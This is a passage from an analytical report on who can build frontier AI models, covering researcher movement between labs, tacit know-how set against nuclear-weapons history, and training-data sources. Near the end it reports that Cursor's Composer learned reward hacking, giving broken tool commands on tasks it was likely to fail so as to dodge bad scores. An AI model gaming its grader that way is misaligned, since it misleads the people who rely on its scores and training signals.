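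The survey is now mainly of historical interest. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* collected the answers in June and July 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Most AI projects at the time were very different from a frontier training run, and the respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough. People may also tend to credit their own skill for a success. The survey is consistent with Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most of the performance of the best models, since a project can need skill to work at all while the quality of the result still depends on compute.

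### Who moves, and where

High pay has not stopped people from changing labs. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired in the previous two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

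DeepMind's position has since weakened further. It hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Zeki figures in Nolan. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They included some very prominent researchers, such as Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the Transformer. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him back along with part of his start-up's team, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

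Meta has spent the most conspicuously on hiring, but by one count its research staff has not grown. According to the data firm People in AI, Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785. The departures were about 19% of its research staff, which implies a total of roughly 4,100. Zeki's figures show Meta hiring three people for each one who left in 2025. The two firms used different periods and job categories, so Meta's ratio of hires to departures may have worsened, or the counts may simply disagree.

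Short tenures can reflect fast hiring rather than high turnover. *People in AI* puts the median researcher's time at Anthropic at 0.8 years, even though its staff had 12 to 16 years of professional experience on average. This is mostly because Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so most of them were new. The report also says that nearly three quarters of the staff joined within those 12 months, which is hard to reconcile with that growth rate. If nobody had left, the share would be 60%. Three quarters would mean that about a third of the earlier staff had left, but Zeki reports that Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left in 2025. *People in AI* uses LinkedIn profiles and keyword searches, so its numbers are good for showing directions of movement but not for exact comparisons.

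Leading Chinese internet firms have also lost senior staff, with more than 100 senior engineers and executives leaving in the 12 months to November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews. ByteDance's model team, Seed, lost nearly 70 technical specialists. About 30 of them went to Tencent, including the researcher who now heads its multimodal team, and a smaller group went to Alibaba. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, kept most of their core staff, though the researcher Guo Daya left DeepSeek for ByteDance (钟, 2026, *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*).

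Money does not decide all of these moves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that several employees had turned down Meta's offers and some would not even talk to Meta's founder, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic lets people leave rather than raise their pay to match a rival's bid, 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports. In Axios's *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), researchers said they cared about access to compute and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. These preferences favour companies that already have large clusters and handicap a government or secretive group that can offer only money.

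### What a researcher takes along

Companies hire leading researchers for what papers and published code don't provide. Axios lists judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. 智能涌现 says companies want the training recipe, much of which a researcher can carry in memory. Some of the recipe cannot be written down, which is one reason to hire the researcher instead of just asking questions.

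Knowledge of failures may be worth the most. Suppose a team tests ten changes to its recipe at $5 million each and one works. A rival that repeats the search and stops at the first success can expect to spend about $27.5 million, because it will need 5.5 tests on average. A rival that hires someone who remembers the results can test only the change that worked, for $5 million. The saving is smaller if the rival has different chips, code or data, because it may have to retest some of the failures too.

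A company can also learn a competitor's methods from candidates it never hires. 智能涌现 reports that some candidates describe their team's methods in interviews, and says interviews are the most common way technical details leak.

A researcher who moves leaves behind the code, the data, the clusters and the rest of the team, so the old employer can often carry on. According to a ByteDance employee, Seed deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires all of the other. The new employer may have no such team for its recruit to work with. Axios points out that research depends on trust and long collaboration, and that frequent departures interrupt it. Luan's laboratory had his experience and Amazon's money, but he left in February 2026 and Amazon later shut it, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its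 AGI Lab*.

The clearest reported case of a hire helping a rival is Zhou Chang, who led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for a package of more than 10 million yuan. 智能涌现 credits Zhou with a quick breakthrough in ByteDance's multimodal models, and says this work became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's successful video generator. The same article reports that Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot in 2026 and is listed as an author on the technical report for its K3 model. Cheng worked mainly on post-training for coding agents, which had been one of Zhipu's strengths.

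We can't tell from either case how much the hire mattered. An author list shows that Cheng worked on K3, but Moonshot might have done as well without Cheng. ByteDance had a lot of compute and was always hiring researchers, so its multimodal models would probably have improved anyway. Good researchers also prefer companies that they expect to do well, so hires would precede advances even if the hires contributed nothing. And people tell these stories about hires that worked out, not about ones like the Tencent research lead who resigned after less than nine months. The close match between Cheng's speciality and Moonshot's new strength is some evidence that the hire mattered, but a convincing test would have to compare many companies that made such hires with similar companies that failed to hire the same people.

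### Whether the pool is growing and spreading

The number of people with the right background is rising fast. Nolan reports that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. The technical staff has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, doubling roughly every 12 months, and by about 152% a year at Anthropic, doubling roughly every nine months. Luan told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. On that timescale, many people who joined after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are reaching the top level now.

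The number of top positions is growing more slowly. Luan expects the field to expand but thinks the number of people with real influence over the best-funded projects will stay somewhat capped, because large teams get in each other's way. If the number of leaders grew from his figure of 150 at the 23% rate for hiring, there would be about 185 after one year and 280 after three. This is a guess. It could be too high if companies keep putting the same people in charge, or too low if more companies start large runs. Demand may be growing faster. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) concluded, on limited evidence, that demand for AI talent was outpacing the growing supply from American universities.

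These figures concern the frontier, where the standard keeps rising. The number of people who can train a model of a fixed capability level can only grow, except as people retire or forget. In 2024 experience with a thousand chips was rare in China, according to 智能涌现, and many investors sought out Liu Yu, a former research director at the company SenseTime who had trained models on more than 4,000. Recruiters now look for experience with ten thousand, and many more engineers have met the old standard since. The number of people who could reproduce a frontier model from two years ago is therefore likely to be several times the number who could lead training of the next one, though nobody has counted them.

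Most moves between companies don't bring in new actors. Three companies took 60% of the people who left DeepMind, and Tencent alone took over 40% of those who left Seed. When a developer gets a method by hiring a rival's researcher, other developers still have to wait for it unless the new employer publishes it. The employer may not, since Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who permanently left universities for industry went on to write 65% fewer papers a year.

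Start-ups are the main exception. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop. Both are new developers with top-ranking leaders, but they are among the few organisations that can raise very large sums. According to ChinaTechNews, founders who came from ByteDance have largely built applications rather than general models. Other senior staff have left the big AI developers for organisations that may never train a frontier model but might be able to reproduce an older one. A Baidu vice president now runs the AI institute of the machinery maker Sany, and the head of post-training for Baidu's Ernie model joined a research academy.

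Movement across borders has spread skill further, especially to China. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found that 70.3% of the DeepSeek contributors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. The 80 contributors with any American affiliation were the most cited group in the study, and most of them are now in China. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google DeepMind, to lead Seed. Most states have neither large clusters nor a diaspora of researchers, but a state with both can hope to recruit this way if the researchers are willing to come.

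A small group with a few million dollars would struggle to hire such people at market rates. A dozen specialists at 10 million yuan each would cost nearly $17 million a year, several times its whole budget. The group would have to find specialists who share its aims, or settle for less experienced engineers and the capabilities of older models. Even one sympathetic specialist might spare those engineers many expensive mistakes.

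## Know-how that is learned by doing

A small group needs an experienced specialist less if it can learn the same things from a manual. Sociologists of science have long asked how much of a specialist's skill a manual could teach, and one of the most thorough studies concerns nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, symbols or code for others to store and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which children learn through practice.

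Know-how that nobody has written down is a much weaker barrier than know-how that nobody can write down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers lost a significant number of uranium centrifuges before they found the cause. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Iran had plenty of written information about centrifuges, but its engineers didn't know that the technicians should wear gloves. Advice like this stops being a barrier as soon as someone publishes it, while a skill that nobody can describe spreads only as fast as people can practise it.

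### The argument from nuclear weapons

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly forget how to make them. Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Physicists understood the principle of the bomb by early 1943, and the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at almost exactly the same moment.

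MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but they thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual explosion came within 25% of it. They used judgement to decide when to trust the program and whether a scratched component mattered. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found he couldn't. New designers with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

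The other main evidence comes from attempts to copy a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain could call on more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years and ended up with a different design. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that China had already tested, and Pakistan then spent several years mastering the implosion system. Even in the United States, a second laboratory, at Livermore, had access to the Los Alamos documents, but its first two tests failed.

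MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the skill might vanish. People could make them again, but would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

### How far the nuclear evidence goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded several weaknesses in their case. Every foreign programme had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design work would have taken alone. Livermore did not have that problem, but it had deliberately tried a new material instead of copying Los Alamos. What Los Alamos needed beyond physics may simply have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. The designers were used to sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and some of them wanted nuclear testing to continue, which gave them a reason to stress judgement.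 Two physicists with long experience of the weapons programme, Ray Kidder and Richard Garwin, have contested the laboratories' argument that the reliability of the arsenal rests on expert judgement, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*

The record of first nuclear tests also casts some doubt on the theory that the essential knowledge can only pass from person to person. Every new nuclear state seems to have succeeded at its first attempt, mostly without much help from anyone who had built a bomb before. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside its materials and institutions.

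Machines can also take over a skill. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Buying equipment does not always help, though. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its nuclear programme but still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff.

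Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. This view fits the nuclear record better than the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge could stop a determined state altogether.

### Judgement in a training run

Engineers who train large models also rely on judgement. One of the best early records of this is the training logbook that Meta released in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model meant to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a run of about two months on 992 chips in which the loss repeatedly shot up and did not come back down.

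The team could not tell from the loss curve alone what to do. The engineers noticed that the trouble tended to occur when a multiplier that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero had itself collapsed to zero, and the values in the model's last layer had jumped. They therefore looked for an earlier saved copy from which both readings would stay normal, made the model adjust more slowly, and restarted from there. They also tried a different rule for adjusting the parameters, which soon stopped making progress, and resetting the multiplier, which fixed some of the failures but not all. The team had to find this out by trial and error on a very expensive machine, but anyone can now read which remedies worked.

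A falling loss can also hide the fact that a model is forgetting what it learned earlier, according to von Csefalvay's *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide that includes code for tracking other warning signs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, ran into a similar problem with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. An early version scored reasonably well on tests but ignored any instruction to play a character, such as a pirate, according to the company's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The team found this only by chatting with the model. The team's data-processing code had removed all instructions of that type from the training examples.

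Bad data, a broken chip or a mistake in the code can make the training loss jump. Engineers can narrow down the cause by going back to a saved copy of the model and running the same data on different machines. If the jump recurs, the data or the code is probably at fault. If it disappears, the hardware probably is. This procedure is easier to write down than how to choose what to check first, and OpenAI's experienced engineers guessed wrong about a bug that affected GPT-4.5.

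Knowing which small experiments to trust is harder still. Hugging Face found that some promising results from small tests did not carry over to larger ones, and it had to restart a training run after a trillion tokens, about an eleventh of the way through. Intuition is not much help either, since scientific papers can make small models worse even though they look like excellent training material. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of a public text collection because they seemed to make training less stable in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They never trained the full model with that text, so they did not find out whether the small test was right.

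### Copying a model compared with copying a bomb

OPT-175B is also a test of replication. Meta took most of the model's settings from OpenAI's published description of GPT-3. OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 on 10 tasks and worse on three, and both models had erratic results on a few others. OpenAI had not released its data or code, so the differences may not be due to tacit knowledge.

Hugging Face helped to organise another attempt to reproduce GPT-3, called BLOOM. Dozens of people spent a year building the software and collecting the training text. The company now thinks that two or three people with enough compute could probably pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. By contrast, the later nuclear programmes all seem to have taken longer than the first. But Hugging Face's estimate comes from people who have trained many models, and it covers only the main pretraining work, not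 the work of everyone who wrote the software those two or three people would use.

Records of interruptions are a more concrete measure. The table's Llama 3 figures come from a talk published by sam.onl (2026), and the last three rows are calculated from the other rows or from the share of failures that software handled.

| | OPT-175B (2022) | Llama 3 405B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 992 | about 16,000 |
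| Length of run | about 60 days | 54 days |
| Interruptions | at least 105 | 419 |
| Average time between interruptions | 14 hours | 3 hours |
| Days of work by one chip per interruption | about 570 | about 2,060 |
| Interruptions that needed manual work | at least 35 | about 4 |

Interruptions came more often in the Llama 3 run because it used about 16 times as many chips. Per chip, they were less than a third as frequent, though the two teams used different hardware and may have counted interruptions differently. Even so, manual work fell sharply. Meta's engineers had to pause OPT-175B at least 35 times, run diagnostic tests, remove the faulty machines and start again. Two years later, software handled 99% of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run, much as equipment had taken over skilled work in PCR.

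The OPT-175B run also gives an idea of what inexperience costs. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculated that the training job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. A team that has to pay for its chips while they sit idle would therefore spend 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as on a run that never stopped. Every real run has interruptions, so inexperience accounts for only part of the extra cost.

### Why this skill is easier to write down

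A nuclear explosion destroys any instruments close to it, so designers see only the combined effect of many processes, which several theories may explain equally well. Engineers can record almost anything during an AI training run. They can save the whole model at regular intervals, return to a point just before a fault and change one thing at a time.

Many of these experiments also take little time and hardware. Hugging Face's first trials of post-training for SmolLM3 took between 30 and 90 minutes on one machine with eight chips. A bomb designer might wait months for a place in the testing schedule, while a newcomer to model training can make many mistakes in a week, at least on small models, and quickly find out what was wrong.

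Published code is identical for everyone who downloads it, whereas bombs made from the same drawings can differ because a supplier changes a material or a new worker handles a part differently. If an experienced engineer has added a setting to the code that prevents a certain failure, it works even for people who have never seen that failure and couldn't explain the setting. They may get into trouble when they change something else, but until then they benefit from the engineer's experience.

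This makes it unlikely that people would forget how to train models, as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined they might forget how to build nuclear weapons. After a long pause in training, people would still have the code, the logs and probably the finished models. They might have lost the practical skill of running very large clusters, especially if the old chips were no longer available.

### What small experiments cannot teach

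Some faults are so rare that only a huge run produces them regularly. At the rate in the Llama 3 figures, a cluster of 16,000 chips is interrupted every three hours, while a group with eight chips would wait more than eight months for one interruption. The small group can rehearse by switching off a machine on purpose, but it can't rehearse a fault it has never heard of. Big models can also become less stable as training goes on. sam.onl's talk mentions frequent jumps in the loss for BLOOM and increasingly frequent ones for GLM-130B, a Chinese model from the same period.

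Hardware also keeps changing, and a fix for one generation of chips may be useless on the next. Some of what engineers have learned therefore goes out of date before anyone has time to write it up properly. Software can reduce this problem. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course taught at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, uses code that engineers can write once and run on different makes of chip. But someone who understands each new machine still has to get the code working well on it.

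Much of the skill also belongs to a team. The British scientists at Los Alamos had worked in many parts of the laboratory, but back in Britain none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium. A company that hires a few engineers from a rival could find similar gaps. Hugging Face had trouble coordinating even within one project. Under deadline pressure, its post-training team began work before all of its tests were ready, and one important test arrived only a few days before the model's release. The team later wished it had agreed with the pretraining team much earlier on which abilities to protect. A new team can read that advice but still has to get into the habit of following it.

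### What a newcomer can learn from documents

Ordinary research papers are a poor guide to this know-how. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on Hugging Face's playbook, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper (Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a lecture at CERN). Training logbooks fill part of the gap. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks going back to 2021 and recommends them as some of the best material for learning to deal with unstable training.

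More systematic accounts have followed. Hugging Face published its playbook in October 2025, after earlier guides to data, large clusters and testing. It describes failed experiments and breakdowns as well as the recipe that worked. The K2 Team's logs and code cover the training of a much larger model. Argonne's course, taught in August 2026, is for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model on one. It covers saving the model, recovering from failures and restarting automatically, with lessons from real runs.

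Open software has also spread this knowledge. Megatron-LM, a well-tested system for training across many chips, has 93,000 lines of core code, and Hugging Face considers it hard for beginners. TorchTitan, a newer alternative, has about 7,000. The playbook lists 11 packages for post-training. These save newcomers a lot of trouble, because RL methods are easy to get slightly wrong and a tiny mistake can waste days of compute.

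A competent engineer can therefore learn how to choose a proven design, set up the training software, watch for common faults and recover from most crashes. Even strong developers start from existing designs. Moonshot AI, for example, based the design of Kimi K2 on that of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face advises developers to start from a design that works and test every change, which is the opposite of what Livermore did with its first bombs.

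Experience of the largest training runs is still hard to get, since the leading companies publish little about their failures. It is also still hard to judge which experiments are worth paying for. Even Hugging Face, which has done as much as almost any organisation to document how models are trained, calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year.

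On this evidence, inexperience will usually delay a new developer and raise its expenses, but not stop it. A state or a rich company could continue after a few failed runs and a year's delay. A small group that can afford only one serious attempt might not recover from a failure that an experienced engineer would have caught on the first day. Such a group would do better to start with much smaller models, where the guides are most reliable and mistakes cost less.

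AI models may be able to supply some of the missing advice. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND argued in 2025 that people should stop assuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). They break laboratory know-how down into separate abilities and argue that AI models can put much of the necessary guidance into words. They also point to the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb using information from the internet despite having no scientific training. One success is little evidence of how many other people tried and failed, and making explosives is different from growing a pathogen. But their argument about AI guidance probably applies better to model training than to biology, because an AI model can read the code and logs directly, whereas in a laboratory it depends on what a person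 notices and tells it. The argument applies less well to failures that companies have kept private, since a model trained on public text would have learned little about them.

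## Training data: what is public, what is private and what is hazardous

A newcomer with chips and competent engineers still needs training data. Most of the text used to train a general-purpose model comes from the public web. Developers add books, news, code, examples written by experts, records of people using their products, and synthetic text. Anyone can download web pages, but only the company that runs a product has records of its use, and some biological measurements exist only in the laboratory that made them.

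### From web crawl to training set

Common Crawl has published snapshots of the web since 2007, and most open training sets start from it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl's snapshots up to 2022, about 16 times as much text as the K2 Team's largest model trained on. Most of this raw text is repetitive or useless.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, described how they turned web pages from Common Crawl into FineWeb, a public set of 15 trillion tokens. They tested their choices by training small models that differed only in their data. They first separated the text of each page from its menus and advertisements. Common Crawl provides a text version of every page, but it keeps too much clutter, and models trained on text the team extracted itself did better. The team then used simple rules to remove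 adult sites, pages that were not in English and pages full of repetition, which left 36 trillion tokens.

Removing duplicates took trial and error. The team first compared all 96 snapshots with one another, starting with the newest, and deleted any page that closely resembled one it had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the pages in the oldest snapshots but hardly improved the models. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of pages that remained were worse than those deleted. These pages had no close copy in any later snapshot, and many were advertisements or lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better and left 20 trillion tokens, which further filters reduced to 15 trillion.

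Quality filtering now usually relies on a model. To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller set drawn from FineWeb, researchers had Meta's Llama 3 rate about 450,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. They ran the classifier on all of FineWeb and kept only 1.3 trillion tokens.

The last step is mixing, where the developer decides how much of each source to use and which documents to repeat. *K2-V2* (2025) repeated web documents according to how many copies the crawl had contained, up to ten times for those with more than 1,000 copies. This treats copying as a sign of quality, which fits what happened with the 2013 snapshot. *Olmo 3* (2025) cut a pool of 9 trillion tokens to a mix of 6 trillion. Nearly 14% of the mix came from academic PDFs that its developers had converted to plain text.

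### What better filtering is worth

Filters can easily discard useful pages. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 184.9 billion web documents, more than three quarters of them exact copies. Removing those and blocking unwanted sites left 39.1 billion. A conventional set of rules would have kept only 12.7 billion of these. One of its rules rejects pages with too few letters, which removes garbled text but also pages full of mathematical formulas. The team's adjusted rules kept 34.2 billion, and later steps reduced these to a corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

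Several teams have measured how much such choices matter by training the same model on different web data with the same compute. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) did this at Nvidia in *Nemotron-CC*, and *FLUX* (2026) reports a more recent comparison. The table gives scores on MMLU, the older version of the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Guessing on MMLU earns 25%. DCLM is the filtered set from DataComp-LM.

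| Comparison | Model size and training text | MMLU score with each data set |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Fang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 280 billion tokens | 35% to 44%, depending on the quality filter |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | FineWeb-Edu 43%, DCLM 53%, best part of Nemotron-CC 59% |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | FineWeb-Edu 28%, Nemotron-CC 36%, DCLM 39%, Dolma 3 41%, CuraWeb 47% |
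| *FLUX* | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | FineWeb 30%, DCLM 32%, FLUX 32% |

These differences are large, but MMLU exaggerates them. CuraWeb's lead over DCLM averaged only 1.8 percentage points across ten tests. A model that scores near 25% on MMLU is doing little better than guessing, so a small improvement in the data can look dramatic. Each team was also comparing its own data set with other people's.

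A 7-billion-parameter model that Li, Fang and colleagues trained on DCLM scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% scored by Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. Patel and Han similarly found that six years of improvements in public data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold.

Filtering may matter less to developers with a lot of compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models for many passes over small samples of Common Crawl. The smallest models did better on filtered text. But on a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on unfiltered text than with any of the five filters tested. Filters discard some useful text, and large models can apparently learn from that text without much harm from the junk around it. The team estimates that for the full 240 trillion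 tokens, unfiltered text would start to do better at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs. This figure is very rough because it is extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. If the trend holds, though, good filters most help developers with the least compute, who can download filtered data for free.

Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their filtering methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". *Institutional Books* (2026) notes that even the makers of open-weight models such as Llama and Kimi reveal little about their data. But working out a good filtering method is not very expensive. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 test models in about 80,000 hours of H100 time, which would cost $240,000 at $3 an hour.

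Others can also repeat a published method when they cannot use its product. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Japanese developers built their own version of FineWeb-Edu to avoid the licence restrictions on Llama's ratings of web pages. They had an openly licensed model rate the same 450,000 pages with the same instructions.

AI agents may reduce the need for skill in selecting data. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents run repeated experiments to choose mathematics examples for fine-tuning. The resulting model solved 65.6% of problems in four tests the agents had not seen, given several attempts at each problem, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on a random selection. But random selection is a weak baseline, and the agents chose fine-tuning examples rather than filtering a whole web crawl.

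### Books, code and expert examples

Books and news articles are harder to obtain than web pages because somebody usually owns the rights, and many older books exist only on paper. Free software can do much of the technical work. *Institutional Books*, for example, describes an open system for cleaning and labelling text from scanned books. But a company that pays for licences or scans a library still gets text that a newcomer cannot download. It is unclear how much this text improves a model. Su and colleagues, for instance, used the same amount of book text in all their training mixtures, so their comparison does not measure the value of books.

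Public code is plentiful. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) combined its own collection of code from the code-hosting site GitHub with code that Nvidia had released, keeping only the permissively licensed repositories from Nvidia's release and removing duplicates. Companies' internal code is private, which gives large software companies an advantage. But a model can learn to program well from public code, so a lack of private code is unlikely to stop anyone from reaching a given capability level.

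The main barrier to getting expert-written examples is money. Specialists have to write worked solutions or demonstrate a task, and each example adds to the cost. A rich company or a state can pay for this, but a small group has to look for published examples or have a stronger model write them. Experts are of limited use in pretraining. Li, Fang and colleagues found that human judgements of quality did not help much in selecting web text, and their best classifier was a simple one that looked at single words and pairs of words. According to Su and colleagues, it had learned from instructions with answers and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

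### Synthetic text

Strict filtering can leave too little text for a long training run. DCLM contains 3.8 trillion tokens, but Su and colleagues note that about 80% of them are near-duplicates, and that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. To get more text, they had an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters rewrite web pages as short summaries, lists of facts, or questions and answers. This added 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens to 4.4 trillion real ones.

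Making useful synthetic text does not require a powerful model either. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained many copies of a small model on 21 billion tokens each, usually half web text and half rewritten pages. Copies trained only on the DCLM web data averaged 13.8 points on 12 tests. The average rose to 15.3 when a model with 1 billion parameters had rewritten pages as mathematics problems, but only to 14.8 when the rewriting model was 27 times as large. The style of rewriting mattered more than the size of the model, and most of the older styles they tested did no better than good web text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which promotes a commercial method, also found that a better rewriting model does not reliably produce better data, although it warns that making good synthetic text is not trivial. Niklaus and colleagues have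 since published their instructions, their software and 486 billion tokens of the synthetic text, so a newcomer doesn't have to repeat their search for a style that works.

Rewriting a text can make its facts easier for a model to learn, but it cannot add facts that the text lacks. Synthetic data therefore relieves a shortage of ordinary text much better than a shortage of private records or laboratory results.

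### Records of people using a product

A company with millions of users has data that nobody else can download. In theory, this creates a feedback loop that a rival without users cannot start. A good product attracts users, their reactions reveal the model's mistakes, and training on those reactions improves the product, which attracts more users.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe such a loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Their example is Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Composer. Cursor releases a version of the model and records how users respond, for example whether they keep its changes to their code. It converts the responses into scores, adjusts the model with RL, checks that nothing important has got worse and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from user interactions.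 In a test on live users, people were 2.3% more likely to keep the agent's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Those are modest gains, and the loop can also teach the model bad habits. Cursor at first ignored cases where Composer gave a tool an invalid command. The model learned to give broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grader. At another point, Composer learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits.

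The training loop needs fresh data because its mathematics is based on the assumption that the scored behaviour came from the version now in training. Cursor therefore releases each new version of Tab, its tool for suggesting edits, then spends 1.5 to 2 hours collecting data for the next step. A rival who stole last year's logs could not use them in the same way.

Other methods can use old records. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the model behind a Tencent code-completion tool to produce what the programmer had eventually written at the point of each suggestion. Programmers then accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%, and more data was still bringing improvement. This is the strongest evidence here that usage data improves a model, but it also weakens the case that having such data gives a lasting advantage. The records came from developers working at Tencent Cloud,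 and the model improved for outside users too, so a large employer may be able to collect enough data from its own staff. Finished code also remains a good training example after the model that made the suggestion is obsolete, so a rival could buy or steal it and still benefit.

Usage data also teaches a model what its users like, but this doesn't necessarily make it more capable. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a scoring model on "love" reactions to a chatbot's answers. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in these reactions after release. Such data is useful to a company that wants a popular chatbot, but probably much less useful for developing dangerous capabilities, since few ordinary users demonstrate how to carry out an attack. The main exception is programming, because a model that programs better may also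 be better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

Composer 2.5 shows that a company with a lot of usage data can come close to the frontier in programming. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a set of coding tests when those models ran below their maximum reasoning effort. But Jackson and colleagues say that models like Composer learn mainly in simulated coding environments, so we can't tell how much of its success came from user data.

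Privacy terms can limit the customer data that an AI provider can lawfully train on. The businesses with the most valuable code and documents have the most reason to insist on contracts that forbid training on their data. A provider with millions of users may therefore be able to train on data from far fewer of them.

Simulated users are a cheaper substitute. *UserLM-R1* (2026) trained a model to play a user with a goal. When people compared whole conversations, the model won 86 of 120 comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and was about level with DeepSeek-R1. These results rank it against other models and don't show how closely it resembles a real person. Jackson and colleagues consider a programmer much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer, and any error in the simulation carries over into training. A company trying to catch up could probably use simulated users to get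 most of the way to a given level of performance, but the company with real users would keep an advantage in adapting to what people want.

### Biological data

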